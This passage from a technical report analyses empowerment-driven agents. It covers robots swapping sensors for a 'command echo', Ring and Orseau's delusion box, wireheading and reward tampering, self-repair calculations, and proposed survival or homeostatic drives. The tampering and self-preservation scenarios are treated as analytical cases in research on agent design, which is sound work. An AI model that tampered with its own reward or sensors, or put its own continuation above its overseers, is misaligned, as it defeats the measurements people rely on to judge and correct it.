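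The agent can have reason to make the swap even when its wheels work. In the corner of a room, two of the five moves fail, so the position sensor gives log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, less than the echo gives. On the open grid the two sensors tie at one step, but a device that stores the whole command sequence gives more information at longer horizons. Over five steps it distinguishes all 3,125 sequences, which gives 11.61 bits, while a perfect position sensor gives 5.93. An agent with a long horizon would therefore have reason to discard a working position sensor.

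Salge and colleagues discuss a similar case, an agent that senses every action it has taken. Like the agent in their 100-cell maze, it has the same empowerment everywhere. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after gods too knowing and powerful to find any structure in the world. They treat it as a problem with the setup and say the modeller should choose suitable limits on sensing and acting. But if the agent can choose its own sensor, the modeller no longer controls those limits, and the greedy rule leads the agent to remove them.

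### Three ways to score a changed sensor

The echo problem arises from the choice of what stands at the receiving end of the channel. Suppose an action would take the agent from environment e and body state b to e′ and b′. A modeller can score the result in at least three ways:

- **By the sensor the agent will then have.** The score is the capacity from later moves to readings produced by the sensor in b′. This is ordinary empowerment with the body included in the world state.
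- **By its present sensor.** The score uses the sensor in b, as if it were still in place and in the same condition.
- **By influence on the world state itself.** The score is the capacity from later moves to the agent's actual position, whatever its sensors register.

The next table applies these rules to the agent on the open grid, again with five moves and one step. Each entry gives the score in bits, first without the action and then with it.

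| Action | Sensor it will have | Present sensor | World state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the dirty lens | 1.39 → 2.32 | 1.39 → 1.39 | 2.32 → 2.32 |
| Cover a clean lens | 2.32 → 0 | 2.32 → 2.32 | 2.32 → 2.32 |
| Mend the wheels, with the position sensor in place | 0 → 2.32 | 0 → 2.32 | 0 → 2.32 |
| Install the echo while the wheels are broken | 0 → 2.32 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Mend the wheels after installing the echo | 2.32 → 2.32 | 2.32 → 2.32 | 0 → 2.32 |

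Scoring by the future sensor is the only rule here that gives the agent a reason to look after its sensors. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), which measures empowerment per unit of energy, calls this version "observation empowerment" and uses it by default. But the rule also rewards the echo, because the echo, like a clean lens, makes the agent's future readings depend more reliably on its actions.

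Scoring by the present sensor removes the reward for installing the echo, because a position sensor would show that the agent still cannot move. But it also removes the reward for cleaning the lens and the penalty for covering it, since the agent scores its future as if it could still see. The protection against the echo may not last either. If an accident or another person installs the echo, it becomes the present sensor, and the agent then has no incentive to repair its wheels.

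Under the world-state rule, repairing the wheels is worth 2.32 bits whichever sensor the agent has. According to Salge and colleagues, early work on empowerment in effect used this rule, because it treated the sensor reading and the world state as the same thing. The rule values working actuators but places no direct value on sensors. An agent that could not see the pushable box would still get the full 7.79 bits beside it, and a completely blind agent would score as well as a sighted one.

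The modeller must also decide what belongs to the world state. The agent's last command may be stored in a memory chip, which is a physical object. If the chip counts as part of the world, an agent with broken wheels can still put it into five different states, so the agent's score returns to 2.32 bits. The modeller can reasonably leave the chip out, but the formula does not require this.

Even with the chip left out, the agent may gain influence over things that matter to nobody. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves a similar result for an AI assistant that chooses an interface for a human. When empowerment is defined over future states, it can rank an interface that gives broad influence over irrelevant details above one through which the human could attain every goal they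 might hold. By the same reasoning, a robot scored on world states might value a working arm less than a tool that scatters sand in countless patterns.

A mixed rule would do better on the examples in the table. It would use the sensor the agent will have, but count only influence that passes through the agent's position on its way to the reading. The dirty lens would then score 1.39 bits and the clean one 2.32. Broken wheels would score zero, as would the echo, whose reading comes directly from the command. Both kinds of repair would keep their value. However, a designer would have to specify position as the quantity that matters, and Klyubin and colleagues introduced empowerment to avoid that kind of task-by-task specification. The mixed rule would also not penalize a sensor that consistently swaps east and west.

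### The delusion box

The command echo is a case of a more general problem, which Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, describe with an imaginary device called a delusion box. The box sits between the world and the agent. At each step, the agent can give it a program that turns the observation coming from the world into the one the agent receives:

o = d(a, oᵉ)

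Here oᵉ is what the world sends, a is the agent's action, which includes the program, and o is what reaches the agent. At the start, the box passes everything through unchanged.

Ring and Orseau consider four idealised agents. The first seeks reward, and since the reward is part of its observation, it sets the box to report the maximum. They argue that it will do so once its estimated probability that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not sooner, where r is the average reward it expects without the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. For an agent that expects half the maximum, this threshold is two-thirds. The second agent seeks a goal defined by its observations, and it uses the box to produce the observations that count as success. The third tries to predict its observations, and it uses the box to make them simple. The fourth seeks knowledge, and it is the only one that avoids constant use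 of the box, because it can learn little about the outside world from a program it wrote itself.

They did not include an empowerment-maximising agent, but their equation indicates how one would fare. Because the agent's action includes the program, it can produce any observation it likes. Its empowerment is the logarithm of the number of possible observations, the most any sensor could provide. Unlike the reward-seeker, it gains nothing from a constant, pleasant picture, which would give it zero bits, so it needs to be able to change the picture at will. As long as the box works, neither the condition of the agent's wheels nor the state of the world beyond the box affects its score.

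Ring and Orseau argue that if the environment can alter the agent's code, then under simplifying conditions the best reward-seeker behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code unchanged, because it has unlimited reward available and needs only to remain able to collect it. Similarly, the agent with the command echo has a reason to protect the echo but none to protect its wheels.

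These are mostly informal arguments about ideal agents, several of which no computer could run. Hibbard notes in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that the arguments are not complete proofs. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, includes a grid with one tile that lets the agent rewrite its sensors to report the largest possible reward. The designers added the tile to illustrate the problem, so it is not evidence that agents find such tricks by themselves. An agent's tampering with its own reward signal is usually called wireheading, after experiments in which rats stimulated the pleasure centres of their brains through electrodes. In 2025, *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* still described empirical demonstrations of it as limited.

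Hibbard's remedy is to define an agent's values in terms of its model of the environment rather than its observations. An agent that knows it has covered its camera with a picture then gains nothing by doing so. The nearest equivalent for empowerment is to measure the agent's influence on the world state as its model represents it. The approach depends on a good model. Hibbard accepts this in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, but replies that an agent with a bad model will fail in much simpler ways, like someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

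In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) analyse a grid in which an agent earns reward for the diamonds it can see in a goal area. The agent can add fake diamonds to its view, and it earns the most by filling its view with them. They find that most remedies take one of two approaches. A designer can have the agent judge the future by the current version of whatever it might tamper with, but then its judgement changes whenever that version changes. Or the designer can use a hidden quantity that the agent cannot influence, which is harder to specify and compute. These results concern reward, so the comparison with empowerment is only an analogy. Still, scoring empowerment by the present sensor has the same weakness as the first approach, and naming the right part of the world state raises much the same difficulty as the second.

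Everitt and colleagues also identify a natural deterrent to tampering. If the agent and its reward function share observations, faking them deprives the agent of information it needs to act well. This deterrent is largely absent with the command echo. The echo responds to each command the same way in every state of the world, so an agent that cares only about empowerment does not need to know where it is.

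*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines plasticity as the environment's power to shape what an agent does. It proves that plasticity and empowerment can be in tension, and speculates that a system counts as an agent only if it has some of each. This suggests a different kind of test, which would require some plasticity towards the world beyond the agent's own circuits. An agent whose only sensor is a command echo has none and would fail, but it would pass if the echo also let through one bit about the weather.

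## A damaged robot that can repair itself: a worked calculation

A robot gives up almost nothing by cleaning a lens in a single step. Most repairs take longer, and the robot can do little else during them. Under the greedy rule, the robot considers only one action ahead, so whether it starts a repair depends on how many options it would have partway through. The model below, which was constructed for this report and is not a published result, calculates when the robot would start.

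### The model

A healthy robot on an open grid has the usual five moves. A damaged robot has lost the drive that takes it north and south. It can move east or west, stay where it is, or start a repair. The repair takes k steps, including the first, and the robot can't move or stop the repair until it is finished. After that the robot is healthy, and nothing breaks again. Its sensor reports only its final position, but the robot knows its own condition and predicts the effects of its actions correctly.

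The moves are noiseless, so n-step empowerment is the logarithm of the number of cells the robot can end up in after n steps. Guckelsberger and Polani (2014) use the same simplification and greedy rule in *Effects of Anticipation in Individually Motivated Behaviour on Survival and Control*, and call n the agent's "mental horizon".

Suppose the robot takes the first step of the repair. The repair will use up the next k − 1 steps, which leaves n − k + 1 steps in which the robot can move in all four directions. The number of cells it can reach is

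2(n − k + 1)² + 2(n − k + 1) + 1

If the robot does anything else first, it is still damaged and has n steps ahead of it. Without a repair it can reach 2n + 1 cells, all in its own row. It can also spend k of its steps on the repair and use the other n − k to leave the row. A healthy robot with n − k moves can reach 2(n − k)² cells outside its row, so the total is

2n + 1 + 2(n − k)²

Both formulas hold when n is at least k. On a shorter horizon, the robot cannot finish a postponed repair and then move, so only the 2n + 1 cells in its row remain. Subtracting the second count from the first gives 4n − 6k + 4, which is positive only if

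n > 3k/2 − 1

A greedy robot therefore starts the repair only if its horizon is at least about one and a half times as long as the repair. The table shows the results for a two-step repair.

| Horizon n | After the first repair step | After any other action | What the greedy robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 cell (0 bits) | 3 cells (1.58 bits) | Refuses to repair |
| 2 | 5 cells (2.32 bits) | 5 cells (2.32 bits) | Either (a tie) |
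| 3 | 13 cells (3.70 bits) | 9 cells (3.17 bits) | Repairs |
| 4 | 25 cells (4.64 bits) | 17 cells (4.09 bits) | Repairs |
| 10 | 181 cells (7.50 bits) | 149 cells (7.22 bits) | Repairs |
| 20 | 761 cells (9.57 bits) | 689 cells (9.43 bits) | Repairs |

Repair takes this robot only time. When repair also uses limited resources, the outcome can be much worse. In a simulation in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026), empowerment collapses as noise increases and repair requires more of them.

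### A short horizon leads to neglect

With a horizon of one step, the robot never repairs itself. One step into the repair, its actions can't affect where it will be a step later, so its empowerment is zero. If it stays damaged, its empowerment is 1.58 bits. On an open grid this comparison is the same in every cell, so the robot always chooses to stay damaged, even though two steps of work would permanently restore its wheels.

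The required horizon grows with the length of the repair. A 10-step repair needs a horizon of at least 15 steps, and a 20-step repair needs at least 30. A robot might therefore clean its lens promptly but never carry out a slow gearbox repair, even if the gearbox matters far more to what it can do.

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* argues that an agent with greater empowerment is, in expectation, better able to keep its body intact, and notes that short-term and long-term empowerment will generally lead to different actions. For the one-step robot, pursuing short-term empowerment prevents the body from recovering, because repair requires passing through a state with no options, which the robot avoids.

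The same state is an exception to Guckelsberger and Salge's claim in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?* that an agent whose empowerment has fallen to zero cannot recover without outside help. Halfway through a two-step repair, the robot's one-step empowerment is zero, but it will be healthy one step later without help. Its two-step empowerment in that state is 2.32 bits. Zero empowerment means that the robot's choices make no difference within the horizon, but a process already under way may still restore its empowerment. The claim holds only if the horizon is long enough to include such processes.

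The robot neglects the repair because it combines a short horizon with a decision rule that looks one action ahead. Changing either can remove the problem. If the robot compares the states it could be in after k actions, instead of after one, it compares a finished repair with a body that is still damaged. The healthy body can reach more cells at every horizon, so even a robot that measures one-step empowerment makes the repair. Salge and Polani describe a more ambitious version, in which the robot calculates the empowerment of every possible state and plans a route to the best one, but they call this infeasible in general.

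The robot will also choose repair if it maximises the sum of its empowerment over enough time steps. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020) trains a policy to maximise the total empowerment expected along its path. Over three steps, a robot that starts the two-step repair collects 0 + 2.32 + 2.32 = 4.64 bits of one-step empowerment, slightly less than the 4.75 bits it would collect by staying damaged. Over four steps, it collects 6.97 bits by repairing itself and 6.34 by staying damaged, so the later gain outweighs the temporary loss of options.

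A designer could also keep the decision rule but let the robot pause the repair at any time and resume it later without losing progress. After the first step of the repair, the robot can still reach its whole row, and it needs one step fewer to get out of the row. It therefore starts the repair whenever n is at least k, so a ten-step repair needs a horizon of ten instead of 15. Being unable to pause the repair accounts for much of the robot's reluctance to start it in the original model.

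Salge and Polani suggest that a robot would be drawn towards a person who repairs it, "if this is modeled in viable timescales". The grid gives a rough idea of how restrictive that condition is. Suppose the robot cannot repair itself, but a person in its row can repair it in two steps once it reaches them. With a horizon of five steps, the robot moves towards the person only if they are at most three cells away. From farther off, moving one step closer brings no new cell within reach, so the robot has no more reason to approach than to move away.

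### A long horizon makes repair easy to postpone

For the two-step repair, the advantage of starting at once rather than one step later peaks at 0.56 bits, at a horizon of four. It falls to 0.28 bits at a horizon of ten and 0.14 at 20. Each step added to the horizon widens the gap between the two options by four cells, but the total number of cells grows with the square of the horizon. The ratio between the two totals, which determines the difference in bits, therefore gets closer to one.

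This makes no difference in the model as it stands, because the greedy robot chooses the higher score however small the margin. But Salge and Polani expect that designers will sometimes combine empowerment with rewards for a task. Suppose that each step of ordinary work earns a bonus equal to 0.2 bits, and a step of repair earns none. A robot with a horizon of four repairs itself, because repair's advantage of 0.56 bits is larger than the bonus. A robot with a horizon of 20 keeps working, because the advantage is only 0.14 bits. The comparison is the same at every later step, so it never repairs itself, and it never takes into account the loss from postponing the repair indefinitely. An error of similar size in estimating empowerment could have the same effect.

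Uncertainty about the damage can also delay a repair. Suppose a robot with a horizon of three may have lost its north-south drive, and will find out before it has to make its next three moves. If it starts the two-step repair now, its empowerment is 3.70 bits in either case. If it waits, its empowerment is 3.17 bits if it is damaged and 4.64 if it is healthy. On average, repair gives higher empowerment only when the robot is at least 64 per cent sure that the drive is broken. Below that, it makes another move first, which is sensible if that move is an attempt to drive north, since this tests the drive.

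### Having the option to repair and using it

A damaged robot that can repair itself has almost as much empowerment as a healthy one, even before it makes the repair. With a horizon of 20 and a two-step repair available, the damaged robot has 9.43 bits of empowerment, compared with 9.72 for a healthy robot and 5.36 for a damaged robot with no means of repair. The self-repairing robot would have a strong reason to keep its repair kit, since losing it would reduce its empowerment by more than four bits.

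This suggests that an agent interested only in having options might keep the kit and never open it. Guckelsberger and Salge write that an empowerment-driven agent "does not necessarily act out all options". In Salge and Polani's example, an agent at the top of a cliff may prefer a place from which it could jump, because jumping is another option. But it does not jump, because at the bottom it would be broken or face a long climb back.

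The greedy rule scores the state that follows an action. A repair leaves the agent with more options, provided that the horizon is long enough to include some movement after the repair, whereas the jump leaves it with fewer. An empowerment-maximising agent therefore uses an option when doing so opens up more options than it closes within the horizon, rather than always keeping its options unused.

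The objection holds for a range of horizons between those two cases. Suppose, for example, that the repair takes six steps and the horizon is seven. A postponed repair would leave one move at the end, just enough for the robot to reach the cells to the north and south of its starting cell. These two cells raise its count from 15 to 17, so the option of repair is worth 0.18 bits. Starting the repair would leave it with only 13 cells, so the robot keeps the option but never uses it.

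*Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* stresses that empowerment assumes an agent free to act in any way during the n steps. The robot's score therefore includes cells it could reach by repairing itself, even if the rule that chooses its actions will never lead it to start a repair.

A robot that can sense its own condition needs an even longer horizon before it chooses repair. Suppose the sensor also reports whether the body is damaged or healthy, but not whether a repair is in progress. A damaged robot that has not started the repair can then end up in the same cell either healthy or damaged, and these count as different outcomes. A robot that has started the repair will end up healthy if the horizon is long enough, so it loses that choice. The threshold for choosing repair rises to n > 2k − 3/2. For a ten-step repair, the robot needs a horizon of 19 instead of 15. For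 a two-step repair with a horizon of two, the two options were tied, but the robot now refuses repair because refusing gives it six possible outcomes and repairing gives it five.

This is an odd result for a sensor we would want a self-maintaining robot to have. It arises because "still damaged" counts as an outcome like any other, and only a damaged robot can choose between it and "repaired". The robot needs to know its condition to plan a repair, but a designer can give it that information without including it in the final reading used to count outcomes for empowerment.

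### Which part to repair first

Now suppose the robot has lost its north-south drive, and its position sensor gives a blank reading half the time, whatever the robot does. Repairing either fault takes one step, and the horizon is four steps. If the robot ignores any repairs it could make later, the scores are as follows:

| Condition of the robot | Calculation | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Both faults | 0.5 × log₂ 9 | 1.58 bits |
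| Wheels repaired | 0.5 × log₂ 41 | 2.68 bits |
| Sensor repaired | log₂ 9 | 3.17 bits |
| Both repaired | log₂ 41 | 5.36 bits |

If the sensor is blank half the time, the robot repairs it first at every horizon, because this doubles its empowerment. Restoring the second dimension of movement always increases empowerment by a smaller factor. It raises the number of reachable cells from 2n + 1 to 2n² + 2n + 1, which is less than (2n + 1)², so the logarithm less than doubles.

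With a less serious sensor fault, the order of repairs depends on the horizon. If the sensor is blank 40 per cent of the time, like the dirty lens in the earlier example, a robot with a horizon of one, two or three repairs the sensor first. At a horizon of four, it repairs the wheels first, by 3.21 bits to 3.17. With more steps, a robot with working wheels can reach more places, which eventually makes up for the readings it misses.

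Leaving later repairs out of the robot's plans also affects which repair should come first. When the sensor is blank half the time and the plans can include the second repair, repairing the sensor first leaves four steps and the option of a one-step wheel repair. The robot can then reach 27 cells, or 4.75 bits. If it repairs the wheels first, it can use one of the four remaining steps to repair the sensor and reach any of 25 cells with a guaranteed reading. It can also skip the sensor repair and travel to one of the 16 cells exactly four moves away, where it gets a reading half the time. Together, those 16 cells count as much as four cells with a guaranteed reading. The total is equivalent to 29 cells, or 4.86 bits, so the robot should now repair the wheels first.

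Both calculations use the same robot, the same faults and the same horizon. They differ only in whether the robot's list of possible actions includes the second repair. The order in which a greedy robot mends itself is therefore not a reliable guide to which part matters more, and a designer who wants a particular order would have to check it for the model the robot actually uses. (Both orders also assume that the robot can only restore its old parts. It could get a higher score than either by installing a sensor that echoes its commands.)

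### Spare parts

A robot that maximizes empowerment has no reason to repair parts that still work, or to keep spares, if its model contains no failures. A robot whose single motor drives all its movement has 2.32 bits of empowerment over one step. With a spare motor its empowerment is the same, because the spare does not let it reach any more cells. If the spare breaks, a greedy robot has no reason to fix it. If a designer applies a small penalty for every part, as in the signal-field experiments, the search for a better body would remove the spare.

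The result changes once the model includes the risk. Suppose each motor has a 10 per cent chance of failing before the next move, independently of the other, and the robot can see when one has failed. With a single motor, its expected empowerment is

0.9 × 2.32 = 2.09 bits

With a working spare, the robot is stranded only if both motors fail, which has a probability of 1 per cent:

0.99 × 2.32 = 2.30 bits

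If repairing a broken spare takes one step, the robot now gains 0.21 bits by doing it, even though its main motor works perfectly. Similarly, in Salge and Polani's cliff example, an agent with noisy movements keeps slightly back from the edge because it could fall by accident.

The spare motor adds more empowerment when failures are hidden. A robot that does not know its motor has failed may command a move but stay in the same cell. The same reading could follow a command to stay. Hiding failures therefore lowers empowerment from 2.09 to 1.92 bits with one motor, and from 2.30 to 2.26 bits with a spare. The spare adds 0.34 bits when failures are hidden, compared with 0.21 when they are visible. These figures also mean that a device that detects failures is worth more to a robot with one motor than to a robot with two.

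These figures depend on a high failure rate and on independent failures. At a risk of one in a thousand per motor, the spare adds only about 0.002 bits over one step, and almost any other action would matter more. The spare gives no protection against a flood that would destroy both motors. A robot that learned its model during a period without failures would assign the spare no value, whatever the true risk.

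### Damage recovery in practice

There appears to be no published experiment in which an empowerment objective led a simulated or physical robot to repair itself, so the predictions above come from the definition of empowerment alone. One likely reason for the lack of experiments is that few robots have the means to repair themselves. Guckelsberger and Salge observe that most current robots, unlike living things, survive being turned off and do not depend on continuous maintenance.

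The closest experiment is in *Empowered Neural Cellular Automata*, which evolved rules for growing a single simulated cell into a square on a 25-by-25 grid over 50 time steps. It selected some populations for matching the square, some for empowerment, and some for both. On average, the populations selected for both matched the square best, and those selected for empowerment alone matched it worst. A control group that split the shape error into two objectives did no better than ordinary selection for shape, so the benefit of adding empowerment did not come merely from having an extra objective. The results were similar for four other shapes and for a finer grid.

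Selecting for empowerment thus helped the cells build a particular body, but something else specified which body to build. The experiment also did not test self-repair, since the experimenters scored the patterns as they grew and did not cut pieces out to see whether they would recover. The empowerment score covered only the signals passed between cells and did not directly include whether a cell was alive or dead.

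Robots that do recover from damage use other methods. According to *Regenerating Soft Robots through Neural Cellular Automata* (2021), most of them change their behaviour to compensate, for example by finding another way to walk, and researchers have paid much less attention to regrowing the lost part. That paper and *Growing 3D Artefacts and Functional Machines with Neural Cellular Automata* (2021) studied regrowth in simulation. In the second, the experimenters cut a caterpillar-like machine in half. A version trained to regenerate regrew 99 per cent of its blocks, while a version trained only to grow regrew 30 per cent. *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* (2026) measured how simulated patterns respond to local damage. Activity rose across a broad area around the wound, and the measured information flow changed direction, pointing inwards near the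 damage and outwards farther away. These simulated systems have a built-in or trained tendency to restore a certain form, whereas the robot in the model repairs itself only when a working body gives it more places to go.

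## Repair under a budget, and agents given a separate drive to survive

Real repairs take time and also use up energy, money or parts that the robot then can't use for anything else. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, a January 2026 preprint by Ioannis Tsiokos, studies this situation in a small exact model. Tsiokos interprets the results through his own "Six Birds Theory", an account of how large-scale objects emerge from small-scale processes, but the definitions and numbers are useful without it.

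### A ring-shaped world with a budget

The agent moves left or right around a ring of cells. The state includes its position, a budget, a clock with two phases, and one bit that records whether the agent's body is damaged. Damage occurs at random. Each action requires a certain amount of budget, and the agent can take only the actions its budget covers. One action is a repair, which Tsiokos can switch on or off.

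He uses the viability kernel, an idea from the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin, to measure whether the agent can last. The kernel is the largest set of safe states in which the agent always has an action within its budget that is certain to keep it inside the set. To find it, a computer starts with all the safe states and removes every state that has no such action. It repeats the check because each removal may leave other states without a safe destination. If no states remain, no behaviour can guarantee the agent's safety.

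Feasible empowerment is channel capacity computed only over action sequences whose total resource use fits within the agent's starting budget. If the agent has three units and each move uses one, a sequence of four moves does not count, even if the agent would have gained another unit in time for the fourth. Tsiokos acknowledges that this simple rule can make the value too high or too low.

A longer horizon adds much less here than on the open grid. Median feasible empowerment was 1.05 bits at one step, 1.66 at two and still 1.66 at five. Longer action sequences use more of the budget, so a smaller share of them fits within it, and random disturbances have more time to make the outcome less predictable.

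### Repair by rule

Tsiokos's main result on repair is about how stable the agent appears to an observer who sees only its position, its budget and the clock, and not the damage. For each description made up of these three values, Tsiokos runs the model for two steps, with the hidden body equally likely to be damaged or sound at the start, and notes the most likely description at the end. He then repeats the procedure from that description. If the second result differs from the first, the original description counts as unstable. Every description was unstable without repair (a score of 1), and none was with repair (a score of 0).

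The agent follows a fixed policy in this test. It always moves right, except that in the version with repair it repairs its body whenever it is damaged and has enough budget. It never calculates its empowerment. Elsewhere in the model, the viability kernel requires only that a suitable action exists, and Tsiokos computes empowerment for states, but no agent uses it to choose actions. No agent in the ring world repairs itself to gain empowerment, and Tsiokos says that empowerment is "not a goal theory".

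The drop from 1 to 0 is also less general than it sounds. Position is part of the description, so an agent that always moves right keeps changing its description whether its body is sound or not. Part of the difference may simply come from the agent standing still while it repairs itself. A separate set of runs, in which Tsiokos changed one feature of the model at a time, gives a different picture:

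| Version | States in the viability kernel | Median feasible empowerment (bits) | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 64 | 1.66 | 0.333 |
| Repair removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repair sometimes fails | 64 | 1.56 | 0 |
| More noise | 64 | 1.15 | 0.333 |
| Actions cost nothing | 64 | 0.79 | 1 |

Here the version without repair is more stable than the full model. The last row is also odd, because making more sequences available cannot lower the capacity of an otherwise unchanged channel. Removing the costs must therefore have changed something else too, such as which moves take effect.

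Tsiokos reports a clearer effect of skill. In his model, a more skilled agent slips less often when it moves. Median two-step empowerment rose from 0.73 bits at the lowest of three skill levels to 1.00 and then 1.34 bits. All actions were free in this test, so the gain came entirely from more reliable movement. One would expect this gain from removing noise. The test compares states that already differ in skill, so it does not show an agent deciding to practise.

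The experiment closest to a repair budget varies the chance of damage from 0 to 0.7 and the cost of repair from 0 to 7 units. A state counts as safe only if the agent has money left and its body is undamaged. Tsiokos describes a boundary beyond which damage is so likely and repair so expensive that the kernel and empowerment collapse together. Across the 64 combinations, the kernel ranged from 56 states to none, and median empowerment from 2.32 bits to zero.

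Part of this joint collapse follows from the definitions. When the kernel is empty, Tsiokos sets empowerment to zero by convention, although a damaged agent might still be able to move around the ring. The kernel also depends on whether damage is possible, not on how likely it is, so a 10 per cent risk excludes the same states as a 70 per cent risk, and the kernel can shrink only when the risk rises from zero. If every move risks damage, the agent can stay in the kernel only by repeatedly repairing a body that is already sound. Feasible empowerment still counts the moves that the agent would have to give up to do this.

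In one check, Tsiokos built a toy system in which an outside schedule sets the next state and the agent's actions have no effect. A model that wrongly lists the schedule as the agent's own action gives 1 bit of empowerment, while the correct model gives zero. A robot whose owner services it every night could make the same mistake and rely on an ability to repair itself that it does not have.

### When the robot keeps its money

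An agent that chose its actions by feasible empowerment might repair itself less as its horizon grew. Suppose the damaged grid robot has a budget of ten units and receives no more. Each move uses one unit, and staying put uses none. The robot can restore its north-south drive in a single step, which uses five units.

With a horizon of five steps, the robot repairs itself at once, because it can then reach 61 cells (5.93 bits), compared with 43 (5.43 bits) if it stays put first. With a horizon of six steps, it can reach 63 cells if it stays put first, but still only 61 if it makes the repair, because its last five units pay for only five moves. It therefore keeps its money, faces the same choice at the next step, and never makes the repair. At a horizon of 20, the gap is wider: it can reach 71 cells if it stays put first and 61 if it makes the repair.

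Once money is scarcer than time, the robot can pay for the repair later and still do anything it could have done by paying now, and unspent money has other uses too. If the robot earned one unit per step, this income would cover its moves and it would repair the drive at every horizon. With a fixed store of resources, however, the greedy rule favours saving them. A robot that valued a working body for its own sake would have a reason to spend them on repair.

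### A drive to stay within safe bounds

Homeostasis is the process by which a living body keeps variables such as temperature and blood sugar within safe limits. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care*, propose that embodied artificial agents should have a homeostatic drive together with a drive for empowerment. Polani, who helped to introduce empowerment, is one of the authors, and so is the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio. (Another version of the paper has the title *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*.)

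They start from two conditions named after ideas in Martin Heidegger's philosophy. Being-in-the-world means that the agent's decision-making, like its body, is part of the environment, so events there can change it. Being-towards-death means that the agent drifts towards death and other terminal states unless it spends energy to avoid them.

An agent has integrity, in their sense, as long as it can avoid terminal states, and loses it once such a state is inevitable. Unlike sensor integrity, this is a property of the whole agent. Health is the likelihood that the agent will keep its integrity over some period. Vulnerability is the extent to which changes in the agent's sensors, actuators or policy make a terminal state more likely. The homeostatic drive leads the agent to act to minimise the likelihood of losing its integrity.

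These definitions are less strict than the viability kernel. An agent that might have a fatal accident, but probably won't, is outside the kernel because nothing guarantees its safety. It still has its integrity because its death is not inevitable.

Christov-Moore and colleagues want empowerment as well because an agent in an unpredictable world cannot know what it will need or what will threaten it. Greater control over its surroundings should help it cope. They give the example of a person who builds up savings without a particular purpose and later spends them on a necessary medical procedure. Sleep, by contrast, temporarily makes an animal less able to act and more vulnerable, but the animal needs it to survive in the long term. An agent that maximized only its short-term empowerment would avoid sleep, much as the grid robot with a short horizon avoids a long repair.

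They also expect an empowerment-maximising agent to be cautious about actions it can't undo. They measure irreversibility by the energy or the number of steps needed to restore the earlier state. Smashing a glass jar is harder to reverse than taking off its lid, and a terminal state is the extreme case. An agent that has learned how irreversible actions close off future options should need stronger reasons to take them.

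The paper suggests simulations in which sensors become less precise as damage accumulates, or in which motors weaken when the agent's energy runs low, but it reports no experiments of its own. Its evidence comes from work on homeostatic reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to reduce the gap between its internal variables and their target values. This work shows that researchers can build agents with such a drive, but not that adding empowerment makes them better at surviving.

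One cited experiment also suggests that motives do not always appear when they would be useful. Two agents each had to maintain their internal balance to survive. An agent helped its partner only when the experimenters made the partner's needs part of the agent's own drive; being able to observe the partner's condition was not enough.

### Valuing varied action

The maximum occupancy principle aims to produce survival without a homeostatic target. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that an agent should try to follow as wide a variety of future paths as possible. The value of a state is the expected total

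Σ γᵗ [ α H(A|sₜ) + β H(S′|sₜ, aₜ) ], summed over all future steps t

H(A|sₜ) measures how varied the agent's choice of action is, and H(S′|sₜ, aₜ) measures how unpredictable the next state is given the current state and action. The weights α and β set the importance of each term, and the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later steps count for less.

Suppose an agent can always choose freely among five actions, with α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.99. Each step is worth ln 5 = 1.61 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and the whole future is worth 1.61/0.01 = 161 nats. If a dead agent's only "action" is to do nothing, its future is worth zero. The agent avoids death because dying would end its choice of actions.

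Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested this in a simulated arena with four rooms, each containing food. The agent used one unit of energy per step and could not move once its energy ran out. It wandered through all the rooms when it had plenty of energy, but went to food with almost no variation in its route when its energy was low. In another simulation, a "cat" could block a "mouse" from reaching food it needed. The mouse usually ran from the cat when it was well fed but risked being caught when it was close to starving.

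The principle is less well suited to repair, because it counts the actions an agent can choose, not what they achieve. A grid robot whose north motor has failed can still choose among five commands, so with β = 0 its variety of action is unchanged and it has no direct reason to fix the motor, even though its empowerment has fallen. Similarly, if a dead agent could still issue five commands that did nothing, the formula would give death as high a value as life. The simulated agents avoid death because the modellers left them only one action at zero energy.

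With β above zero, the agent may value a fault. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues simulated a cart balancing a pole on a track, with controls that sometimes failed on the right-hand side. As β increased, the agent spent more time on that side, and under some settings this shortened its expected life considerably. A worn motor that slips at random could also be attractive to such an agent, whereas an empowerment-maximising agent would normally want to repair it, because random slipping makes the outcomes of its actions harder to tell apart.

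Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, argues that the maximum occupancy principle contains a hidden survival constraint. When a real organism dies, its body breaks down and spreads into many disordered states. This raises entropy, so an agent that sought only entropy should seek death. The simulated agents avoid death, he argues, because the modeller has already separated each agent from its environment, given it a set of actions, and treated death as the loss of those actions.

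This objection is strongest when β is above zero, because disorder in the world counts in the agent's favour only in that case. Kiefer notes that the original experiments mostly used β = 0. Even then, the modeller has to decide what counts as an action. The objection applies less to empowerment, because disorder that does not depend on the agent's actions adds nothing to channel capacity. A decaying body therefore has zero empowerment, however many states it passes through.

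### Three kinds of agent in one grid

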